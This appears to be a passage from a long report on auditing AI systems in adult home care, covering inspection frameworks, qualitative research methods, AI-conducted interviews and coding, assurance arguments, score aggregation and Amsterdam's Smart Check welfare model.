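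The council's motives are easier to investigate. If the business case for the assistant is a table of visits it will save, and the press release is about companionship, the auditor can compare the two. Green, in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, uses the term "care-washing" for caring language that disguises conduct serving a company instead of its users. She worries about AI companies in particular, and one of her examples is the talk of genuine care in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Such wording alone doesn't prove bad faith, but it doesn't give an auditor a reason to skip the tests either.

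### How inspectors judge human care

Inspectors had to work out how to judge care long before AI. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed three kinds of evidence: structure, process and outcome. For home care, structure includes how many trained carers the agency employs, process includes whether they arrive on time and lift people safely, and outcome includes whether clients have pressure sores.

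Each kind of evidence has a weakness that another can partly offset. A well-staffed agency can still give poor care. Records of process usually come from the people whose work is being assessed. Outcomes depend on much besides care, since a frail man may fall even with good care. An inspector who finds pressure sores therefore looks for missed visits that could explain them, and then for a staff shortage that could explain the missed visits.

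England's regulator, the Care Quality Commission, asks whether a service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. Its inspectors read care plans and rotas, watch staff at work and talk to clients, relatives and carers. In care homes they can also use the Short Observational Framework for Inspection, designed for people who can't easily describe their experience. The inspector sits in a shared room and notes at regular intervals a few residents' moods, what they are doing and how staff treat them. Home care has no shared room, so an auditor would have to ask to observe in the client's home, and both the client and the carer may behave differently with a visitor there.

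The scandal at Stafford Hospital shows what can happen when officials rely on the wrong evidence. Between 2005 and 2009, staff at the hospital left patients in soiled sheets and without water within reach. In February 2008, the regulator of hospital trusts judged the trust that ran the hospital fit for greater independence. Robert Francis's public inquiry reported in 2013 that the trust's board had concentrated on finances and targets and had not listened enough to patients and staff. Families had been complaining for years. Statistics were useful too, because an unusually high death rate helped prompt the investigation that exposed the poor care.

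In the home-care example, the three sources might give different pictures of the same morning. The rota shows a 30-minute visit, the carer's phone shows that she left after 11 minutes, and the client says her carers are "always lovely". The client may mean it and still not have had a proper wash since Tuesday. The auditor will learn this only by asking her what happened during the visit, as well as what she thinks of the carers.

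### The Oxford project and the 6-Pack of Care

The most developed attempt to say what good care requires of AI is *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* (2025), from the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. It describes a project that began in February 2024 and brought together more than 70 people and organisations. People who draw on care, care workers, care providers and technology suppliers each had a working group, and another group scrutinised the results. The participants agreed that responsible use of AI "supports and does not undermine, harm or unfairly breach fundamental values of care", which include dignity, equality, and choice and control.

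This criterion is incomplete because it doesn't specify what evidence would reveal a breach or when a breach is fair. The project's guidance goes further by setting out "I" statements, which people who draw on care can use to check whether others are using technology responsibly, and "we" statements, which providers and developers can compare with their own work. The "I" statements let people judge the care they receive, as the fourth phase requires. A council could turn these statements into interview questions, though it would still have to decide how many bad answers count as failure.

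Many of the care workers interviewed for the project had not started using generative AI, but others used it to write care plans and meeting notes, especially if English was not their first language. This may well improve the notes, but a fluent paragraph about a client's morning is weaker evidence if a chatbot wrote it from a few words. Auditors should therefore ask how staff produce their records.

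In April 2025 the project found that the Care Quality Commission had published no clear guidance on using AI in care. The Institute for Ethics in AI has since reported that official government guidance for social care includes the project's outputs, and that the project led to a permanent group, the AI Alliance in Care.

Green and Tang's "6-Pack of Care" applies Tronto's phases of care to AI systems in general. Its first four principles are Tronto's four qualities: attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. The fifth, solidarity, corresponds to caring with. Green and Tang add a sixth, symbiosis, under which an AI system should serve one community, seek no wider power and be easy to switch off when the community no longer needs it. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* presents the scheme as a complement to technical safeguards.

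Some of its proposals would suit an audit. Tang holds that the people who suffer a harm should define it, and points to Weval, a website where communities write their own tests for AI models. The council's clients could describe 50 occasions when the assistant misunderstood or upset them, and the auditor could rerun those situations after every update. This would cover failures that the supplier had never thought of. The tests would still cover only the assistant's replies, so they couldn't show whether anyone came to the door. Under solidarity, Tang wants people to be able to move their data to another supplier, because a company whose customers can't leave has little reason to listen to them. An auditor can read the contract to check whether customers can move their data.

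There is little evidence so far that the scheme improves care. Tang (2026) reports that scam advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year in Taiwan, and credits this to giving citizens a voice. But Taiwan also passed a law that made online platforms liable for such advertisements, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the consultation.

### Whether a checklist destroys care

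Some people would object to assessing care at all. Green writes that care exists in "presence, trust, and small, unseen acts of recognition", and an act is no longer unseen once somebody has to record it. A carer who must record that she asked about someone's grandchildren will soon be asking in order to complete the record. Tronto's own approach also seems to count against fixed criteria, since she holds that caring well starts from a particular situation rather than from abstract principles.

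After the Stafford scandal, nearly all English hospitals adopted "intentional rounding", in which nurses visit each patient at set times, ask a standard list of questions and record that they have done so. In *Intentional rounding in hospital wards* (2019), Harris, Sims and colleagues found very weak evidence that it worked as intended. Staff worried that it oversimplified nursing and put accountability ahead of responding to the individual patient. The council's chat assistant similarly asks every client the same question every morning and logs the answer, but no nurse is involved.

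Evidence supports the objection, but it applies mainly to checklists that carers must complete as they work. An auditor can instead use a list to check a sample of visits afterwards, which adds nothing to the carers' daily paperwork. The auditor can also observe care before deciding what to measure. In ALGOCARE, a research project on AI in long-term care, researchers study care work at first hand and then develop metrics for how explainable AI systems are.

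A checklist is also much better at detecting neglect than at recognising good care. If a client reported a fall and nobody responded for two days, the council failed her, even if its carers showed her kindness that nobody recorded. A council with no such failures has avoided the worst neglect, but its carers may still be brisk and indifferent. Detecting neglect is still valuable, because the families at Stafford would have been glad of even a basic check that patients had water within reach.

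Fixed criteria will still miss needs that their writers did not foresee. Tronto notes that looking again at whether care has worked often reveals new needs, so the auditor should ask each client what she needs that nobody has asked her about. A client might say that she would like the carer to come before nine, because she used to go to church. The auditor can return a month later to check whether the visit time has changed.

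## Gathering and checking evidence from the people affected

If a client says she is afraid to complain, the auditor has learned something important about one client. To find out how the council treats its clients in general, the auditor has to choose carefully whom to ask and interpret the answers in a way that other people can check. This work is slow, and participants may get little in return for it, but it can reveal harms that nobody had designed a test to detect.

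### From a list of people to a finding

An auditor starts by mapping everyone the system affects. *Community-led AI Audits* (Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum), a guide from the Spanish auditing group Eticas, points out that a system's users are often not the people it harms. For example, personnel officers use CV-screening software, but applicants suffer from its mistakes. In the home-care example, the map should include clients, families, carers and social workers, as well as people whom the council refused and people who never applied. The council has no list of those who never applied, so the auditor would have to look for them through doctors' surgeries, charities and churches.

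The next step is to choose a sample for variety instead of matching the proportions of the whole group. If the auditor picked 30 of the council's 1,200 clients at random, there would be about a three-in-four chance of missing all 11 deaf clients who live alone. A sample chosen for variety would include two or three of them, along with people who gained hours, people who lost them and people who stopped answering the assistant. The drawback is that the auditor can't use the results to estimate percentages for all clients. If nine of the 30 people in this sample kept quiet out of fear, it doesn't follow that 30% of all clients did.

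*Efficiency vs Depth in AI-Generated and Human-Synthesized Thematic Analyses* (Pechilis, Getahun and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of sample. It studied 17 Ugandan women recovering from surgery for fistula, an injury that can cause incontinence. The researchers chose women from different regions whose recoveries had gone differently. An experienced researcher interviewed each woman privately in a local language for about an hour.

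Before recording anyone, the auditor needs their written consent, on a form that explains what will be stored, how long it will be kept and who will see it. Removing names may not be enough to protect people in a small town, where a quotation attributed to "a deaf widow of 83" could identify her to the duty officer.

Researchers then label passages in the transcripts with short codes, such as "afraid to complain". Six members of Pechilis's team developed their list of codes over three rounds. In each round, they coded the same transcript separately, then met to discuss the differences. Once the list was final, a second person checked the coding of each transcript, and the team grouped the codes into themes. The analysis took about 74 hours, including 59 hours applying codes. At that rate, 30 interviews would take about 130 hours to analyse, not counting interviewing and transcription.

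The auditor should show participants the draft findings and ask them to point out errors. A client might explain that she kept quiet because she likes her carer, not because she was afraid. If she and the auditor still disagree, the report should give both readings. It should also describe disagreements among participants. If carers think the chat assistant saves them time and clients' daughters think it has replaced visits, the report should say so instead of summarizing views as "mixed".

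### Choosing a method

| Method | What it is best at finding | Main costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Reasons, fears and events missing from the records | About four hours of analysis per interview, and people forget or hold back |
| Observation on site | Habits that people wouldn't think to mention | Days of a skilled observer's time, and people may behave differently |
| Diaries | Small events that people would forget before an interview | Daily effort from participants, some of whom will stop |
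| User-driven audits | Faults that only someone with the user's background would recognise | Cheap per user, but coverage is uneven |
| Community-led audits | Harms a group already knows about, and people whom outsiders can't reach | Months of building trust |
| Citizens' panels | What residents think the council ought to do once they know the facts | Several days of members' time, and few members may be clients |

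Observation and interviews can improve each other. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), researchers first observed meetings where caseworkers used algorithms, then held 20 interviews in which they asked about frustrations they had seen. An auditor who spent a morning beside the council's duty officer might see her close a dozen alerts unread and could then ask her why.

In a user-driven audit, ordinary users test the system themselves. *Vipera* (2025) describes an earlier tool, WeAudit, that 45 users used to examine generative AI, both individually and together. According to *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026), users have found harms that researchers overlooked, including stereotyped portrayals of non-Western cultures. But most of these audits rely on users reporting a bad experience, so a client who enjoys the assistant's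 flattery wouldn't report it. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) reports that in workshops with educators in Hawai'i, local context affected which outputs people considered concerning. The council's auditor should therefore recruit testers in the town instead of using a national online panel.

In a community-led audit, the affected group also helps to choose the system, the questions and the methods, and it uses the results to press for changes. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues show how this can give auditors access they would otherwise lack. For their audit of Azul, an insurance program that estimates customers' age, body mass index and smoking status from their faces, an organisation for people with Down syndrome recruited participants who trusted it. For a study of ride-hailing services, a Roma organisation supplied the locations of settlements that official records leave out. Community members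 can also use data-protection law to request the records a company holds about them and pass them to the auditor. Home-care clients could request their records in the same way if the supplier refused to cooperate.

A citizens' panel is a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations. It is better suited to questions about values, such as whether a daughter's unpaid help should reduce her mother's care hours. It is a poor way to find out what happens in clients' homes.

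### Harms that tests had missed

A case like the home-care example happened in Arkansas. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes how the state began setting home-care hours with an algorithm, which severely cut them for most residents in the programme. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas heard from many clients in her position and sued. The litigation revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and that the state's supplier had used a version that ignored problems with diabetes. Hundreds of people had received the wrong number of hours.

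*Data Justice Stories* (2022) reports that clients in several states developed body sores or skipped meals after algorithms restricted their care. The developer of one such algorithm has stressed that it was meant to divide resources equitably, not to determine how many hours of care people need. A statistical comparison between groups could have shown that it divided resources equitably even if every client had too little care.

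For *Data Patching*, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had taken a record from one institution to another and had trouble using it. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and two researchers coded the transcripts. They found that both institutions often followed their own rules correctly, yet a valid medical report or qualification lost its value when it moved from one to the other. Some people paid gatekeepers or had to obtain the same evidence again. An audit of either institution alone might have found nothing wrong. Many of the services did not involve AI, and the researchers recruited only people who had had difficulties, so the study can't show how common the problem is. But a council could easily cause the same harm if its application form had no place for a hospital's discharge letter.

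The third case is RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Eticas interviewed inmates, prison workers and advocates before testing the program's predictions statistically. Inmates knew the least about the program, and prison workers did not feel able to contradict its estimates. Measuring the predictions' accuracy would not have revealed either problem.

These cases don't prove that qualitative work usually finds more than tests do. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), conference attendees examined AI systems for harms to queer communities. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't run a technical audit of the same systems, so they can't show that the attendees found anything it would have missed. Rahman and colleagues didn't audit the institutions separately either. The evidence from Arkansas is stronger, because clients' complaints there led to the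 discovery of specific errors in software already in use.

### Recording developers' daily choices

People interviewed after a system is finished may have forgotten the options they rejected. Wu therefore proposes "ethnographic audit trails", in which a researcher works alongside the developers and keeps a dated record of their choices, the alternatives they considered and the people who influenced them. Programmers already use software that logs all changes to their code, but the log may not show the reasons for them.

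The idea came from a study Wu conducted between October and December 2023 at a foundation that was building a system to summarise international conferences. The developers had asked a linguist and a debater how conversations work. The linguist divided them into questions and answers, and the debater divided the answers into key points and supporting facts. The developers then instructed the software to produce summaries in this form, so what it kept depended partly on two people's opinions. Wu also heard the lab's manager worry that the chatbot might mistake a politician's personal opinion for a country's official position. The manager called this a performance problem, but it could also have misled users.

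A researcher at the home-care supplier might have heard one person propose subtracting four hours of care when a client has a spouse at home, and another ask about spouses who are frail. If the team put off that question to meet a deadline, an auditor who arrived a year later would find the subtraction but no record of the question.

Wu acknowledges that nobody has yet tested these trails as an auditing method. A researcher can't follow every small change, and companies may not let researchers in. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation and wrote some code, and he noticed that people with more programming skill got more access. That is awkward for an audit, because someone who helps build a system is no longer independent of it. It would also be too late for the council to use the method on software it had already bought, though it could ask for a trail of the next version.

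### Checking the quality of the evidence

Qualitative researchers often stop interviewing when new interviews no longer add themes, a point they call saturation. *Factors Influencing Adoption of Large Language Models in Health Care* reports saturation after about 25 of its 30 interviews. Saturation is reassuring only if the sample is varied, since 25 clients chosen by the council might all say the same thing.

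Interviews can also miss rare problems. If a problem affects one client in 50, there is about a 55% chance that none of 30 randomly chosen interviewees will have had it. A sample chosen for variety can do better if the auditor guesses correctly who is at risk. Either way, reaching saturation doesn't prove that the interviews have found every problem.

Auditors can also check whether two people code the same passages in the same way. For example, two coders could read the same 100 passages and decide whether each one expresses fear of losing care.

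| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Coder 1: no | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 85 passages, but they would have agreed on some of these by luck. Coder 1 says yes to 45% of the passages and coder 2 to 50%. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes to 0.45 × 0.50, or 22.5%, and no to 0.55 × 0.50, or 27.5%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 50% they achieved:

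κ = (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70

*Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) classifies a kappa between 0.60 and 0.80 as "substantial" agreement. The 15 disputed passages are also worth reading. Coder 2 found fear in ten passages where coder 1 did not, perhaps because only coder 2 counted remarks like "I don't like to bother them". The coders should decide whether such remarks count as fear and then code the passages again.

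Agreement scores that correct for chance can be low even when coders usually agree, if nearly all the ratings are the same. In *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two coders rated how relevant people's answers were. They gave identical scores 93% of the time, but a measure similar to kappa was only 0.37 because almost every answer got the top mark. A report should give both the percentage agreement and the chance-corrected score.

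Coders can also agree and be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained people and five AI models labelled messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. An education expert then compared sets of labels without knowing who had produced them. On several topics, the human coders agreed fairly well, but the expert judged that they had all applied the label too narrowly. Two auditors from the same firm might both miss the same things in what frightened people say, so it would help if a former client or carer also read some of the passages.

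Finally, the auditor should look for cases that contradict the emerging conclusion. Suppose most interviewees say they don't complain because they fear losing hours. The auditor could seek out clients who did complain and ask what happened. If nearly all of them had a daughter who rang the council for them, the auditor should narrow the conclusion to say that clients with nobody to speak for them are afraid to complain, which is a problem the council can address.

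### Four objections

A client's fear is a fact about her, though her account of it depends on her and on the person interpreting it. An auditor who publishes the definitions of the codes and the contrary cases gives other people a way to challenge the interpretation. Some people still dismiss this evidence as subjective. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) drew on interviews with 75 technologists and found that ethical concerns based on lived experience often struggled for acceptance, while quantified work had gained some legitimacy. This is evidence about which arguments technologists respect, and it doesn't show which arguments are correct.

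Nobody can repeat an interview exactly, since a client who has told her story once will tell it differently the next time. But another auditor can ask different clients the same questions and see whether similar themes appear. Some concerns can also become repeatable tests, as *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes. For example, clients' own tests of the chat assistant's replies can be rerun after every update, but there is no such test for whether a client dreads the morning message.

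The loudest people can dominate public meetings and any audit that relies on volunteers. Interviewing people separately before they meet as a group reduces this problem, and so does inviting particular people instead of waiting for volunteers. A charity that recruits participants may still favour its own members. The auditor can also steer a group without meaning to. The groups in *Queering the Audits* had 30 minutes each and worked from a shared analytical structure, which may partly explain why they reached similar findings.

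The objection that this work doesn't scale is mostly correct. Thirty interviews can reveal a problem but not how many of the 1,200 clients have it. The usual solution is to follow the interviews with a survey that measures how common the problem is, though AI may now offer another.

### Interviews conducted by AI

For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company's AI interviewer spoke to people in 159 countries and 70 languages in December 2025. Anthropic explains that researchers set a study's goals, and Claude drafts the interview guide and conducts the interviews. Human interviewers could hardly have worked at this scale at a reasonable cost. But the participants were all Claude users, so the study can't represent people who avoid AI. A council that interviewed clients by chatbot would likewise hear least from those who never answer the chat assistant.

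Guven and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of AI and human interviewers. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or a small AI model. The typical interview lasted about 28 minutes in both groups, but the AI asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers. Students interviewed by the AI wrote 65% more in total. Their answers were just as relevant and not detectably less specific, though the study was too small to rule out an advantage for human interviewers of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by people did.

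The human interviewers were trained but not experts, and they had to type, so they couldn't use a reassuring voice. The AI model was far smaller than today's leading ones. It also malfunctioned on the first day, and the researchers discarded the four interviews it did that day. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the best current models would compare with a skilled interviewer talking to a client in person at home.

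People who depend on public services may be less comfortable with AI interviews than students are. Currie, Liu and colleagues tried them with 29 caregivers of children with asthma, all living in subsidised housing in Washington, DC (*Evaluating a large language model-powered system for semi-structured interview in health research*, 2026). Although 27 felt comfortable, 13 would have preferred a human interviewer and only five preferred the AI. Some needed help from researchers in the room because of poor eyesight or little experience with computers.

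The study had no human interviews for comparison and did not analyse what the caregivers told the AI. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes evidence that people accept AI interviews from the untested claim that their answers are as rich as those given to human interviewers.

*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) suggests using AI interviewers for sensitive topics such as money, because people may give a human interviewer answers that make them look good. It advises against them when emotion is central or when the interviewer needs to probe deeply. A home-care interview about fear is both sensitive and emotional, so this advice gives reasons for and against using an AI. If an AI does the interview, it shouldn't be the council's chat assistant, because clients may reasonably assume that the council reads what they tell the assistant.

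### Interviews coded by AI

Pechilis and colleagues also gave their 17 transcripts to a tool based on GPT-4o. It produced a list of codes and a written analysis in about 2.5 hours, compared with 15 hours for the equivalent human work. The tool found 39 codes and the researchers found 54, with 35 in common. But in one analysis, half the quotations it gave about women's experience of fistula were not in the transcripts. In another, it quoted a woman who had been told she was meant to die, but left out her next sentence, in which she spoke of suicide.

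GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Liu and colleagues found that newer models are better at labelling. In the 515 comparisons between human and AI labels where their expert had a clear preference, the expert chose the human labels 51.5% of the time. The choice of model mattered more than the choice between human and AI. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of cases, but preferred GPT-4o to them in only 40%.

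People were still much better at recognising intentions that the teachers hadn't stated. The expert upheld 86% of the human coders' disputed uses of one such label, about adapting support to pupils' different levels, and 27% of the models'. This was one expert's view of messages about teaching. But coders also have to infer what a client leaves unsaid in a comment like "I don't like to bother them", so a council would be unwise to let a model code comments for fear without human help.

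A model may also make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found that the errors earlier models made in coding interviews with Rohingya refugees were related to the characteristics of the people interviewed. If a model missed fear more often in clients who speak English as a second language, the auditor would wrongly conclude that these clients were less afraid than others. An auditor who uses AI should therefore have people code a sample from each group and compare the model's error rates. Someone should also check every quotation against the recording.

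### What participants risk and what they get

A client who depends on the council for help with washing has a good reason not to criticise it. Currie and colleagues note that worry about repercussions is one reason marginalised people don't take part in research. The auditor can lower the risk by not telling the council who took part, interviewing clients without their carers present and getting the council's written promise that nothing clients say will affect their hours of care. The auditor may have to report an account of abuse to the authorities, and should explain this limit on confidentiality before each interview.

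Participants also do work that other people are paid for. The women in Uganda received about $11 each, and Guven's students got a free lunch. An audit that pays its consultants by the day can afford to pay clients an hourly rate, including for the time they spend checking the findings. In some places such payments can reduce a person's benefits, so the auditor should check the rules before offering money.

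Even well-paid participants may find that nothing changes. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* proposes a ledger that links people's concerns to later checks on the system. The council could publish a simple version that lists each request, its answer, the official responsible and a date. It could refuse requests, as long as it gave reasons. The auditor can also compare the dates of the consultation and the decisions. If the council signed a five-year contract for the chat assistant in March and first asked clients about it in May, the clients had no say in whether to adopt it.

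## Combining the evidence and acting on it

By now the home-care auditor has approval rates, loneliness scores, message logs and interview transcripts, and some of this evidence conflicts. The auditor has to combine it into one report that a council committee can act on, without using the neatest number to draw conclusions about things it doesn't measure.

### The argument for using both kinds of evidence

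An audit that serves accountability needs to combine tests with interviews and observation, because whoever holds the council to account needs to know about problems that either kind of evidence alone would miss. Some ethical claims, such as the claim that carers never humiliate clients, are beyond any available measure, so auditors need interviews and observation to examine them. They need tests to find patterns that the people affected can't see, such as a small bias against one group.

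People who want audits to use only repeatable measures would reply that humiliation matters but isn't an auditor's responsibility. Brown, Davidovic and Hasan (2021), in *The algorithm audit*, hold that a genuine audit provides "consistent and repeatable assessment", but two interviewers may form different impressions after talking to the same client. A supplier could fairly object to losing a contract over an impression. Diakopoulos reports a similar warning from other researchers, that audits can't capture some of AI's effects on society.

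If someone develops a reliable questionnaire about humiliation, the auditor should use it. Until then, leaving the subject out will mislead councillors, who will read a pass as a verdict on the whole system. Even Brown and colleagues consider a narrative assessment, with test results where possible, more informative than a score. If the auditor reported only measurements and said on the first page that nobody had checked for humiliation, the committee would still have to get that evidence elsewhere.

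Other critics expect the numbers to displace all other evidence. Widder interviewed an engineer who disliked filling in model cards, short documents that describe an AI model's uses and limits, because a colleague might answer the same questions differently. His team was building software to produce the answers instead. Another interviewee, the only woman of colour on a virtual-reality team, asked for virtual hands in more than one skin colour. She cited research on diversity, then explained how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. She was told that nobody had asked for the feature, and users got grey hands instead.

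These individual accounts can't show how often this happens, but a council could easily treat a client who dreads the morning message in the same way. Widder still sees a use for counting, which can reveal what happens on too large a scale for anyone to see directly. He proposes "humble technical practices" that make clear what a number can't show. In an audit report, this could mean printing the interview findings beside the approval rates and treating a bad result in either as enough to fail the system.

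Court cases show most clearly why accountability needs both kinds of evidence. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) point out in *A relationship and not a thing* that harm from AI often originates in data about whole groups, while American courts mostly hear individuals who can show a personal injury. Robert Williams could sue over the Detroit police's use of facial recognition because they had wrongly arrested him, but nobody can sue simply because the training data were biased. Someone challenging the home-care software would have a similar problem. A comparison of hours could show that the software gives a group too few, and a client's account could show what losing hours did to her, but either alone would make a weak complaint.

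A more radical objection is that a thorough audit can make a bad idea respectable. If the council should never have let software allocate care, careful tests and sympathetic interviews may only help it keep doing so. This objection goes beyond audit washing because it applies even to an honest, competent audit. The argument for combining evidence still holds, but only if the auditor is free to conclude that the council should stop using the system and clients are free to refuse to help improve it.

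### Which evidence to collect first

An auditor can interview people first and use what they say to choose the tests. Suppose several clients say their hours fell after a hospital stay. The application form asks how much help they received at home over the past month, and they had received none because they were in hospital. The auditor can then compare hours before and after hospital stays for all the council's clients, which might not have occurred to anyone otherwise. The comparison should leave out the clients who prompted it, since the auditor already knows their hours fell.

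Starting with tests is quicker and helps the auditor choose whom to interview. If clients on one housing estate stop answering the assistant three times as often as clients elsewhere, an interviewer can go there to find out whether the phone signal is bad or the messages are upsetting. But tests cover only people who appear in the data, so the auditor can't use them to find anyone who never applied for care.

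Two teams can also work in parallel and compare their results only at the end. If they agree, the evidence is stronger, because neither could steer towards the other's conclusion. Using two teams costs more, and they may answer different questions unless they agree on the criteria beforehand.

In a system's first audit, the auditor should probably start with a dozen interviews, then run the tests, and then visit clients whose results the tests can't explain. Starting with tests makes more sense in a repeat audit, when the auditor already knows which harms are likely.

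### Linking metrics to people's interests

After testing an algorithm, the auditor has to work out which results matter to whom. Brown and colleagues propose a method for this. The auditor establishes what the audit is for and how people use the algorithm, then lists everyone the algorithm could affect and their interests. The auditor also scores the algorithm on metrics such as accuracy, societal bias, explainability and data security. In a "relevancy matrix", the auditor then rates how much poor performance on each metric would threaten each interest.

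Their example is software that grades students' essays. Social bias in the grades is only slightly relevant to a student's privacy but highly relevant to her interest in not being discriminated against. Openness about how the software uses her data is highly relevant to her privacy. It is also somewhat relevant to discrimination, because software that learns from students' data could compound an existing bias.

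A small matrix for home-care clients might look like this, with the software's score on each metric in the top row:

| Client's interest | Societal bias: good | Explainability: poor | Data security: fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting enough help | High relevance | Medium relevance | Low relevance |
| Keeping health details private | Low relevance | Low relevance | High relevance |
| Being able to challenge a decision | Medium relevance | High relevance | Low relevance |

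The auditor looks for low scores with high relevance. In this case, the software's poor explainability threatens clients' ability to challenge decisions, because they can't dispute a reason that nobody can give them, and the good score for bias doesn't make up for this.

Brown and colleagues present the method as a sketch that needs more work. An auditor who has never depended on a carer may misjudge relevance when rating it, so clients should help to fill in the matrix. The published metrics don't include whether people are afraid to object, but the council's auditor could add this and score it from the interviews.

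### Assurance arguments

The matrix identifies problems, but it doesn't show how the evidence supports an overall conclusion. Safety engineers use an assurance case for this, a structured argument that divides a main claim into narrower claims and supports each with evidence. Britain's offshore industry adopted such arguments after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics.

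For the home-care system, the main claim might be that the assistant is ethically acceptable for clients who live alone. A narrower claim would be that somebody acts on every fall a client reports. The evidence for this would be message logs, staff records and phone calls to clients. Setting out the argument this way exposes its gaps. For example, if the only evidence is a staff rota, the council has shown who was on duty but not what they did.

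Porter and colleagues consider the use of a system ethically acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably object to that use. In *Ethics in conversation* (2023), Kaas, Porter and colleagues applied this test to Dora, an automated system that telephones patients of Britain's National Health Service and works out who needs to speak to a clinician. In one study of cataract patients, Dora identified 94% of those whom an eye specialist would have picked.

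The ethical analysis found that individual clinicians had little say in whether their hospital used Dora, yet might get the blame for its mistakes. Such a study could not have found this problem. Assessments of Dora had also covered risks to clinicians less thoroughly than risks to patients, hospitals and the developer.

One rule Kaas and colleagues applied was that nobody should bear only risk. The council's assistant would clearly break this rule if a deaf-blind client couldn't use it but got fewer visits because the council bought it, however content the other clients were.

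These were interim results from four workshops among the paper's six authors, three of whom worked for Dora's developer. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) argues that such a case has moral legitimacy only if the people affected take part.

People who argue for a conclusion are also tempted to look only for evidence that supports it. In 2009, a British inquiry examined the safety case for the Nimrod, a military aircraft, after one exploded over Afghanistan and killed 14 people. It found that the people who wrote the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe. The council's auditor should therefore write the best possible argument against the assistant as well, and ask clients to criticise both arguments.

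### Why one overall score hides failures

Councillors may ask for a single score because it would be easy to publish and compare, but an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a system scores 9 out of 10 for fairness, 8 for wellbeing and 1 for care, because nobody responds to falls at weekends. Its average is 6. Another system that scores 6 on everything has the same average, even though people who fall at weekends get help. The first system's supplier could also raise its average by improving fairness from 9 to 10, which would probably cost less than weekend staff.

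Weighting the scores doesn't solve this. If care counts double, the first system's average falls to 4.75, so whoever chooses the weights can decide whether the system passes a threshold of 5. Using the lowest score as the overall result prevents a good score from offsetting a bad one, but it makes a system with one failure look the same as one that fails at everything.

The audit report should give a separate result for each criterion and say that failing any of them requires a response. Brown and colleagues accept that numerical ratings may suit industries with narrow uses of algorithms, such as tenant screening. Even there, they keep the score for each metric separate from the metric's relevance to each interest.

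### When the evidence disagrees

Checking a finding against evidence of a different kind is called triangulation. It often produces disagreement, and an auditor who decides how to handle this only after seeing the results can simply pick a winner. These rules should be in the audit plan:

- Check that the sources answer the same question. A survey of clients who live alone can't contradict an interview with a woman who lives with her son.
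- Use one confirmed case to reject a claim about everyone, but not a claim about most people. A single ignored fall disproves "we respond to every fall", while one lonely client doesn't disprove "most clients are no lonelier".
- When a test finds no harm but interviews do, report the smallest effect that the test could have detected and whether its proxy could register this harm at all. Don't withdraw the interview finding because the average didn't move.
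- When a test finds a gap that nobody has complained about, keep the gap. The people affected may have had no way to notice it.
- Don't count sources as votes. Three analyses of the same application forms share whatever is wrong with the forms.
- If the conflict remains, report both results and let the committee act on the more serious possibility. Checking on a client who turns out to be fine costs an hour, and failing to check on one who has fallen could cost her life.

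### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to follow nearly all the recommendations of responsible AI advocates when it began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated together. Welfare investigators could demand an applicant's bank records or visit their home unannounced, and the payment might arrive late. More than half of these welfare investigations found no wrongdoing.

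The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the choice of metric affected which group seemed worse off. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But 39.6% of the Dutch applicants it flagged were innocent, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch ones. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also tested its human caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found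 that they had the opposite bias, against Dutch applicants and women.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrongful flags. However, Lighthouse found that the correction had widened a gap between parents and non-parents that the city had not looked for.

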